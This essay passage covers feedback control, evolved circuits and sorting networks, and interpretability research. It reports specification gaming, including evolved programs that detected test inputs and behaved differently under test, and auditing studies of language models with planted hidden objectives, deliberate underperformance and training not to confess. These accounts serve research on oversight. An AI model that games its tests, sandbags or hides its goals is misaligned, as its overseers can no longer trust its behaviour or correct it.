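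A controller can also often work without measuring every variable that matters. Ott and colleagues' method needs only one measured quantity, because its recent values can replace the unmeasured variables. This works only if the unmeasured variables affect the measured one. For example, if two logistic maps run without influencing each other, no amount of data about the first can determine the second's state.

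### What feedback makes worse

Feedback that reduces some disturbances makes others larger. Hendrik Bode, another engineer at Bell Labs, found a law that describes this exactly. Let *S* be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If *S* is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and if *S* is 2, feedback doubles it. *S* depends on how fast the disturbance oscillates, that is, on its frequency *ω*. For linear systems whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies, Bode's sensitivity integral is

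∫ ln *S*(*ω*) d*ω* = π × (sum of the growth rates of all unstable motions)

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal worsening at others. Stein compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but never gets rid of it. For an unstable system there is extra dirt from the start.

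Real equipment responds accurately only up to some frequency, so the engineer can spread the dirt over only a limited range of frequencies. Stein gives the example of a person balancing a stick on one hand. A tilt grows at a rate of √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is the stick's length. That is about 3.1 per second for a one-metre stick and 9.9 per second for a ten-centimetre one. If a person can respond to movements of up to two cycles a second and spreads the dirt evenly, *S* is about 2.2 for the long stick and 12 for the short one. Almost anyone can learn to balance the long stick, but nobody can balance the short one by hand.

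The same short equation describes both sticks, so engineers understand them equally well. Full understanding is therefore not enough for control, just as seeing a wall is not enough for a driver who sees it too late to brake.

The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a similar problem. At its most demanding design point, deviations in pitch grew at a rate of about 6 per second, doubling in about an eighth of a second. Several design teams used advanced methods to look for a controller with the usual safety margins. According to Stein, whom Grauer quotes, they argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. Stein later did a rough calculation with Bode's integral. He took 40 radians per second (about six cycles per second) as the highest frequency at which the aircraft could respond accurately, and found that *S* had to reach about 1.7 at some frequency.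 Guaranteeing the usual 45-degree margin would have required *S* to stay below about 1.3.

Grauer has since found mistakes in Stein's reasons for the figure of 40. For example, Stein thought that the airframe began to vibrate at about that frequency, but the vibrations began at about 70. Grauer still confirms Stein's general point that instability limits the margins any controller can achieve. The X-29's engineers got permission to use smaller margins, and the two aircraft made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992.

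### Controllers that adjust themselves

A robust controller follows a fixed rule that works for a bounded set of systems. An adaptive controller changes its rule while it operates, so it appears to need less knowledge in advance. One simple kind raises its gain as long as it detects an error. By about 1980, engineers had proved that some adaptive controllers were stable, provided the real system had the form the designer assumed.

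Charles Rohrs and colleagues tested that condition in the 1980s. They simulated an adaptive controller on the slow system it was designed for, with an added fast response that the designer had left out. An ordinary fixed controller would have coped with the addition. But a small, persistent disturbance kept the error from reaching zero, so the adaptive controller kept increasing its gain until the neglected fast response made the whole system unstable. Three short equations can describe that system, so its complexity was not the cause. Engineers responded by limiting how far the gains could move and by making controllers ignore very small errors. Both remedies require someone to decide beforehand how large the gains and disturbances may be.

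An adaptive controller had already contributed to a fatal accident. The X-15 rocket plane flew from dense air to the edge of space and back, and its control surfaces were far more effective at low altitude than at high altitude. The third X-15 had a controller that raised its gain until a slight oscillation showed that the system was close to instability, then lowered the gain. This worked on more than sixty flights. On 15 November 1967, an electrical fault disturbed the aircraft's systems during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument, and the aircraft turned sideways and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

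Adams recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was now diving into thicker air. The controller began a violent pitching oscillation, and its gain stayed too high. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams. The controller was only one of several causes. It had worked well in the conditions its designers had in mind, but they had not tested it in a dive after a hypersonic spin.

### Learned controllers for fusion plasma

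Control of fusion plasma now relies partly on rules that no person wrote. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, which is a very hot gas of charged particles. A tall, narrow plasma performs better but is unstable, and without constant correction it hits the wall within milliseconds. Engineers have traditionally controlled it with separate controllers, each designed and tuned by hand.

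In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced most of the usual separate controllers on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne with a single neural network. They specified the position, current and shape they wanted for the plasma, and trained the network by trial and error in a simulator. With no further training, the network then ran on the real machine, where it read about 90 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and briefly held two plasmas at once.

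The network's rule is hard to state, but the simulator used to train it relies on people's knowledge of plasma physics. The group varied the simulated plasma's properties during training so that the network would work for a range of possible plasmas, much as in robust control. They also avoided training in conditions where they did not trust the simulator. The network can therefore be a black box only because people understood the physics well enough to build a realistic simulator, and the machine has separate protections in case the network fails.

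In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues used forecasts to control the plasma in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. They trained one neural network on records of past experiments to predict tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field lines break and the plasma may escape. A second network adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk below a threshold that people had chosen. Control therefore did depend on prediction, but the first network made the forecasts, not a person, and they reached at most 300 milliseconds ahead. The evidence comes from a small number of discharges on one machine, so it does not show how well the same networks would work on a larger reactor.

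### Conditions for feedback to work

Feedback can keep a system on target only if someone can measure whether it is on target. It moves the measured value toward the target, even when that value differs from what people care about. Black's circuit was only as accurate as *β*, and a thermostat whose thermometer reads three degrees too low will keep the room three degrees too warm. When the goal is hard to measure, as with a patient's health or a company's honesty, better feedback may improve the readings without improving the patient's health or the company's honesty.

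The controller must also correct errors before they grow too large, and must act even faster if the system adapts to its corrections. The system has to survive the errors until they are corrected. An exact model or an integrator can reduce those errors, but neither helps if the first error destroys the system.

Hurricanes meet few of these conditions. An essay in The Transmitter recounts that in 1947 an American team dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The hurricane then turned and struck Georgia, and nobody could tell from a single case whether the ice was responsible. A later programme, Project Stormfury, tried for years to weaken hurricanes without success. AI Impacts thinks that weather is partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but that anyone steering it would have to readjust their efforts every day. By contrast, Ditto's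 group had recorded 2,350 swings of the ribbon before they tried to control it, and if a correction failed, another swing followed about a second later.

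## Experiments with circuits and programs that no one designed

The neural network that controlled the plasma in Lausanne learned its rule by trial and error, but physicists had built the simulator in which it trained. An evolutionary algorithm can produce a working system with much less design. It starts with random candidates, scores each one on a task, discards the worst, and copies and recombines the best with a few random changes. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. People choose the building blocks and the scoring method. The result may work well even though nobody can explain how.

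### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a circuit that he evolved on a real chip at the University of Sussex in 1996. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can reconfigure. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 grid. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of these hundred cells did and which neighbours it took signals from.

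The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and a steady 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson did not provide one. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each generation had 50 circuits. A computer loaded them onto the chip one at a time, played each one ten half-second tones in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best of the first 50 circuits gave 5 volts whatever it received. By generation 3,500 the best circuit made only infrequent errors, and these disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson took his final circuit from generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials.

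To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as he could at constant values without harming performance. That left 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so they should not have been able to affect it, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Holding one of them constant made it much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

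A human designer would have tried to exclude such effects. Thompson explains that nobody could design with equations for every interaction in the silicon, so engineers divide a system into parts they can understand one at a time and restrict how the parts affect one another. Wolfram gives a similar reason why engineers keep to systems whose behavior they can foresee. The evolutionary algorithm did not need those restrictions because it used only measurements of what each circuit did. Thompson thinks his circuit takes up much less of the chip than a human design would, but he does not compare it with one.

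The circuit was reliable only in conditions like those in which it had evolved. The chip's temperature had ranged from about 26 to 36 °C during the experiment, and within that range the circuit worked perfectly. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones flickered a small fraction of the time. When he loaded the same settings into a different part of the chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent, and it took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type.

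Thompson and a colleague later tried to explain the circuit and found that it responds to the length of each pulse. The output takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping from high to low. This is strange because the circuit seems inactive during the pulse. Its logic settles within about 20 nanoseconds of the pulse's start, and neither power measurements nor probes inside the chip detected any further activity until the pulse ended. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips ever did the task. The researchers' best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They could explain much of the rest. The unconnected cells, for example, lie beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical and seem to alter their delays.

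This partial explanation helped Thompson and his colleague judge whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. The evolutionary trials could not show this, because each lasted only five seconds, and even a simple circuit can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour. Every high pulse returns this circuit's logic to the same state, so errors have little chance to build up from one cycle to the next. They concluded that long-term faults were highly unlikely, though this was not a proof, because they did not understand the mechanism that records the length of the pulse.

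### Sorting networks and the tests that evolved with them

Danny Hillis, who co-founded the computer company Thinking Machines, chose a task that is easier to check. A sorting network puts numbers in order by a fixed sequence of exchanges. Each exchange compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five exchanges are enough for four numbers: positions 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 2 and 3. If the input is 3, 1, 4, 2, the first two exchanges change nothing, and the other three produce 1, 3, 4, 2; 1, 3, 2, 4; and 1, 2, 3, 4.

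People had reduced the number of exchanges in a network that sorts 16 numbers from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used simulated evolution to search for small networks. He used populations of 65,536 networks, which all started with the same 32 exchanges that most of the best known networks have in common. The remaining exchanges were random. A computer scored each network by the share of test cases it sorted correctly, and the better half produced the next generation. The best network had 65 exchanges, the same as the human record of 1962.

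Hillis saw two reasons for this. The population tended to settle on a fairly good network that no small change could improve, and most test cases soon became so easy that nearly every network passed them. So he let the tests evolve too. He added a second population, made up of groups of 10 to 20 test cases, and a group scored well if the network it faced failed to sort them. When many networks shared a weakness, test cases that exposed it became more common, and those networks lost their advantage. With these test cases, which Hillis called "parasites", evolution produced a network with 61 exchanges.

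That is one more than the 60 exchanges in M. W. Green's handmade network of 1969, which is still the smallest known. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* reports that the minimum has been proved only to lie between 57 and 60. Dobbelaere's search program has since found another network with 60 exchanges, and the program holds the record for many larger numbers of inputs.

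In a 2016 Web of Stories interview, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis says that he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but "couldn't explain how they worked". He had said much the same two decades earlier, in *Close to the Singularity*, about programs that began as random instructions. The 61-exchange network was less alien than those programs, because its ancestors started with 32 exchanges from human designs.

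### Certainty without an explanation

Someone who cannot explain a 16-input network can still be certain that it works. Sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, but the zero-one principle makes it unnecessary to test them all. It states that a network that sorts every string of zeros and ones also sorts every other input. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such strings, and a computer can test them in less than a second. The proof is short:

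1. Suppose that a network fails on some list, so that a number *a* comes before a smaller number *b* in its output.
2. Go back to the original list and replace every number with 1 if it is at least *a*, and with 0 if it is smaller.
3. Each exchange puts the smaller of two numbers first, so it also puts a 0 before a 1. (If both are 0 or both are 1, swapping them makes no difference.) Every position therefore ends up with the 0 or 1 that belongs to the number that was there before.
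4. The output now has a 1 where *a* was and, after it, a 0 where *b* was. The network has failed on a string of zeros and ones.

A network that fails on some list must therefore fail on at least one of these strings. For example, without its last exchange, the four-number network turns 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4, which wrongly puts 3 before 2. Replacing 1 and 2 in the input with 0, and 3 and 4 with 1, gives the string 1, 0, 1, 0. The shortened network turns this into 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order.

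Once a network has passed all 65,536 tests, anyone can predict its output for any input, even if nobody can say why those particular exchanges work. The network is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a system must be simple enough to understand fully in order to be controlled, at least if users care only about the result.

The certainty depends on knowing one fact about how the network works, that it consists only of exchanges. A black box could sort all 65,536 strings and still fail on any list that contains a 7. Gumbau Mezquita's inspectors had the same difficulty with a program that misbehaved after its last test. But anyone can read through a list of exchanges and confirm that it contains nothing else, without understanding why the network sorts.

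People also have to trust the program that runs the tests. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent's search for a 31-input network with fewer exchanges than the record of 180. Checks of the test program included three valid networks and five invalid entries, one of which was the record network with an exchange missing. There are more than two billion possible strings of 31 zeros and ones, but knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the work of testing it. When the agent fixed the first 60 exchanges in a regular pattern, only 28,024 different unsorted strings could reach the rest of the network.

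### What tests can establish about the circuit

Nobody has found anything like the zero-one principle for Thompson's circuit. Its behaviour depends on the particular chip and on temperature and supply voltage, which can each take infinitely many values. Thompson proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature and with varying voltages. He warned that this might fail because nobody could expose the circuits to every combination of conditions.

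Some physical knowledge makes a limited number of tests more informative. Thompson found that warming or cooling the chip shifts the frequency at which the output changes. If the shift is gradual, tests at 26 and 36 °C are also evidence about 31 °C. Because each pulse resets the logic, a test of a few cycles is better evidence about a year of operation than it would be without the reset. Statistics can help with differences between chips. If 300 randomly chosen chips all work, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of such chips do.

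People can also restrict the conditions in which the circuit runs, instead of testing it in more of them. A thermostat could keep the chip between 26 and 36 °C, where the circuit worked perfectly. For many purposes this would be enough control over a circuit that nobody can explain, though it would not give the certainty that is possible with a sorting network.

### Meeting the measure and missing the intent

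Thompson and Hillis could both state exactly what they wanted, but doing so is often much harder. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers. In many of them, an evolved system scored well without doing what its makers intended.

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving them, on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Hillis did not need to test for this, because exchanges can only move numbers, not delete them. In another experiment, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers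 stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate got a perfect score.

Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They produced a force that would have been disastrous on a real carrier. The number was too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

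In an experiment by Charles Ofria, a test became unreliable because programs evolved to evade it. Ofria wanted to prevent a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because programs had evolved that detected the test inputs and did not copy themselves in the test environment. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. Programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates during the run itself.

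Lehman and colleagues think this gap between measure and intent is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises researchers. Their collection cannot show how often it happens, because they asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions. In most cases, the researchers noticed the problem by examining the result, then corrected the score or the simulator and tried again. They could keep trying because the failures did no harm. One group of physicists gave up, however. Their search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point, and after they corrected their model, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law.

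### Complete specifications and sufficient tests

Another anecdote from Lehman and colleagues ended better. Babak Hodjat was evolving a multiplexer, which forwards one of several input signals, and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues suspected an error in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible input and found that it was always right. They discovered only afterwards that it relied on the order in which their system evaluated the rules.

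They could be sure that the multiplexer worked before they could explain how, because they had a complete specification and a test that covered every case. A system can meet an incomplete specification and still do harm, as Feldt's brakes would have done, and it may fail in conditions that the tests left out.

Engineers rarely have both a complete specification and the ability to test every possible input. Addition has a complete specification, but a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 585 years. Engineers can use formal verification instead, but they need to know the circuit's structure to do it. Driving, medical care and conversation have no complete specification, so people who train neural networks for these tasks have to score the results with an imperfect measure, and they can test only a sample of situations.

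In *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of *Out of Control*, Hillis proposes using his method to evolve software that flies an aircraft, alongside programs that try to make it crash. He says he would rather fly with the result than with software he had written himself. Elsewhere he compares such software to a human pilot, whom passengers trust although nobody can explain how the pilot's brain works. But passengers can rely on the long record of other human pilots, and a newly evolved program would have no such record. And the programs that try to cause crashes could find faults only in conditions that the simulator includes.

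Out of Control reports that when a student asked the biologist Stuart Kauffman how one could be sure that evolution would not produce something unwanted, he replied, "You can't." This is too pessimistic about sorting networks, which can only reorder numbers. Flight software can do much more damage, so engineers would have to limit its actions in some other way, perhaps with a simple separate program that takes over when the aircraft is close to a stall.

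## Experiments on what comprehensibility costs and what it gains

Thompson did not compare his evolved circuit with a human design, but machine learning researchers can make that kind of comparison. They can train one model that people can read and another without that restriction, give both the same task, and measure how much performance the readable one loses. They need to test separately whether people can control the readable model any better, because a restriction that barely reduces performance may not improve control much either.

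### Three rules against 130 factors

Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 facts about each person, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares it with a model that predicts arrests within two years and consists entirely of the following rules:

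1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. On those data, the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. Neither is very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time there, and that a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions did about as well.

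The short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of three-entry forms.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. COMPAS is not her best evidence for this, because she reports that its formula would probably be readable if the company published it. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that a short model can match a long secret one, but not that it can match one nobody can understand.

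Her work on New York City's electrical grid is a better test. She and her colleagues tried to predict failures from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. They gained much more by reading the models and correcting the mistakes they noticed in the data. In the end, their most accurate models were simple ones.

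CORELS puts an explicit price on simplicity. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can take an enormous amount of computation, although CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data. A readable model may therefore take more computing and expert time to build without being less accurate.

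Rudin also explains why accurate simple models might be common. When data is limited, many different models often predict about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is plausible for rearrest, which depends on many things that courts don't record. But the argument gives no reason to expect an equally accurate simple model where extra complexity keeps improving predictions, as it has for language models.

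### Language models with most of their weights removed

A language model's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies signals passing from one part of the network to another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each part affects many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

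The models learned from Python code. To measure how readable they were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then measured the size of the circuit for each task, meaning the part of the model that does the work:

1. Switch off as many of the model's internal units as possible by fixing each one at its average value.
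2. Stop when the remaining units can only just keep the error at a set level. The usual level corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.
3. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining units.

The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits with the same error in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and a later part of the network copies the type to the place where the text ends. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, but they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

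Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, which recovers some of the lost capability. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. At that rate, matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost at least $100 million.

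Better methods might reduce this inefficiency, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones, and they do not expect to train a frontier model this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

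Removing weights from a finished model may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained image model left its weights in more clearly separated groups but did not shrink the circuits that recognised each class of object.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small, readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. Drori then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, so pruning can evidently create an ability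 as well as reveal one. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning data were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and outputting the pronoun of the opposite sex. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on these sentences. When both names were of the same sex, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. Anyone who relied on one of those circuits would have wrongly predicted the model's behaviour in the cases that the pruning data left out.

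Drori regards this as a fault in the pruning method, not as evidence against training sparse models. Other tools can mislead in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a popular circuit-tracing tool on a toy model whose workings were already known, and found that the tool could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. The resulting explanation predicted the model's outputs correctly but was wrong about how the model computed them.

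Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters, without choosing a particular task. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had an AI model write a short description of those places. A description passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent.

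About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models reliably passed. In the fairest comparison, between two models of the same design that Drori trained on the same stories, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best case about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no short description that held up, so these small, expensive models are still far from fully understood.

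### A layer of named concepts

A much less demanding method makes only one layer of the model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Most of it is a transformer, the usual kind of network for language. Before the output, the company added a layer that represents more than 33,000 named concepts. The score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts, further concepts the model learned without names, and a remainder. A person can see which named concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

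Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models also differ from it in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale. The models with concepts improved slightly faster as computing increased, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a handicap of the smallest ones, where the concept layer takes up much more of the model. It makes up about 89 per cent of a model whose transformer has ten million parameters, but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B.

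The drawback is small partly because the layer explains less. It can show that a legal concept made a word more likely, but not how the transformer arrived at that concept. Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models route more of each prediction through the concept layer, but their measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. A model could therefore score well even if most of its predictions depended on unnamed concepts.

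Gao and colleagues tried to make every connection readable, which increased the computing required at least a hundredfold. Guide Labs made only one layer readable, and the increase was far smaller. The extra computing thus depends heavily on how much of the system people need to understand. Neither result establishes how much a frontier model would require. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits, which is close to what one would expect from Dyson's law.

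### Predicting a failure and repairing it

One of Gao and colleagues' circuits shows how a readable model can help people predict its mistakes. The circuit's task is to close a list in Python with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average. When they tested the complete model on long nested lists, it wrongly closed them with one bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

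Behavioural tests could also have found this fault if someone had thought to try long lists. Because the researchers knew the circuit, they knew where to look for faults outside the conditions they had already tested.

Knowing the cause of the fault does not make it easy to fix. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets in 100 symbols, an average of 0.02, and a flat list has one in 10 symbols, an average of 0.1. The model should output two brackets for the nested list and one for the flat list, but the nested list has the lower average. No threshold gives the right answer for both, so adjusting it would only exchange one error for another. A proper repair would have to replace the averaging with a count.

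Gao and colleagues changed a dense model's behaviour by using a sparse one as a guide. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal signals into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one belonged. A second edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. These edits are a form of control that depends on partial understanding, though only over one symbol at a time. Gao and colleagues present them as preliminary.

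### People who could see the formula

Understanding a model may help the people who build it more than the people who use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested users in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that was often but not always accurate.

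In the first experiment, 1,250 people each saw one of four versions of the model or no model. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-feature formula was easy to follow because it just added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. For ordinary apartments, all four versions predicted the same prices, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

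People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations judging from the test statistics. They reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box did, but they followed its predictions no more closely. On ordinary apartments, everybody would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

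The last apartment was chosen to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $1,050,000 for bathrooms alone and made the price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which repeated the first with prices more typical of the United States.

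In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before the researchers introduced the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again did worse than those who did not, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups corrected the error better when warned, and the researchers then found no significant difference between them.

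These participants had a model simple enough to calculate by hand, yet a two-sentence warning helped them more than the formula did. The researchers, however, had used the formula to design the trap. They saw how much it added for each bathroom and knew it would overprice an apartment with too many. Understanding the model made its failure easy to foresee for someone looking for one, but it did not prompt ordinary users to look.

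The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee, so they had little reason to examine the formula closely. A doctor who studies a model before using it on patients might do better, as happened with the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk. The experiments show that people can understand a model completely and still fail to correct it, but they do not show that transparency is generally harmful.

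### Auditors looking for planted flaws

Nobody can calculate a large language model's output by hand, so people who examine one rely on interpretability tools. Researchers test these tools with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors who do not know what the flaw is try to find it. In one game in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another, auditors who could see only the models' behaviour failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

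Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

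The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which did not look inside the audited model, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

The interpretability tools did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the weaker training against confession, five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which altered the model's internal signals to make it more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3 per cent because the model then often confessed to faults it did not have.

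Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, because some of those features concerned governance and regulation. With two of the tools that generated varied prompts, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the model cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder provided a good clue by finding features about the format of programming contests. Like the people who saw the price formula, the auditor did not use the relevant information it had. It kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the flaw.

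The comparison partly measures how well the researchers prepared each tool. The same plain-text method was no better than conversation when the auditor had to write its own openings, and in two thirds of the attempts the auditor never used the method. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that stronger agents may benefit more from the same tools. The scoring is also generous, since the auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. And because every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, the results cannot show how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none.

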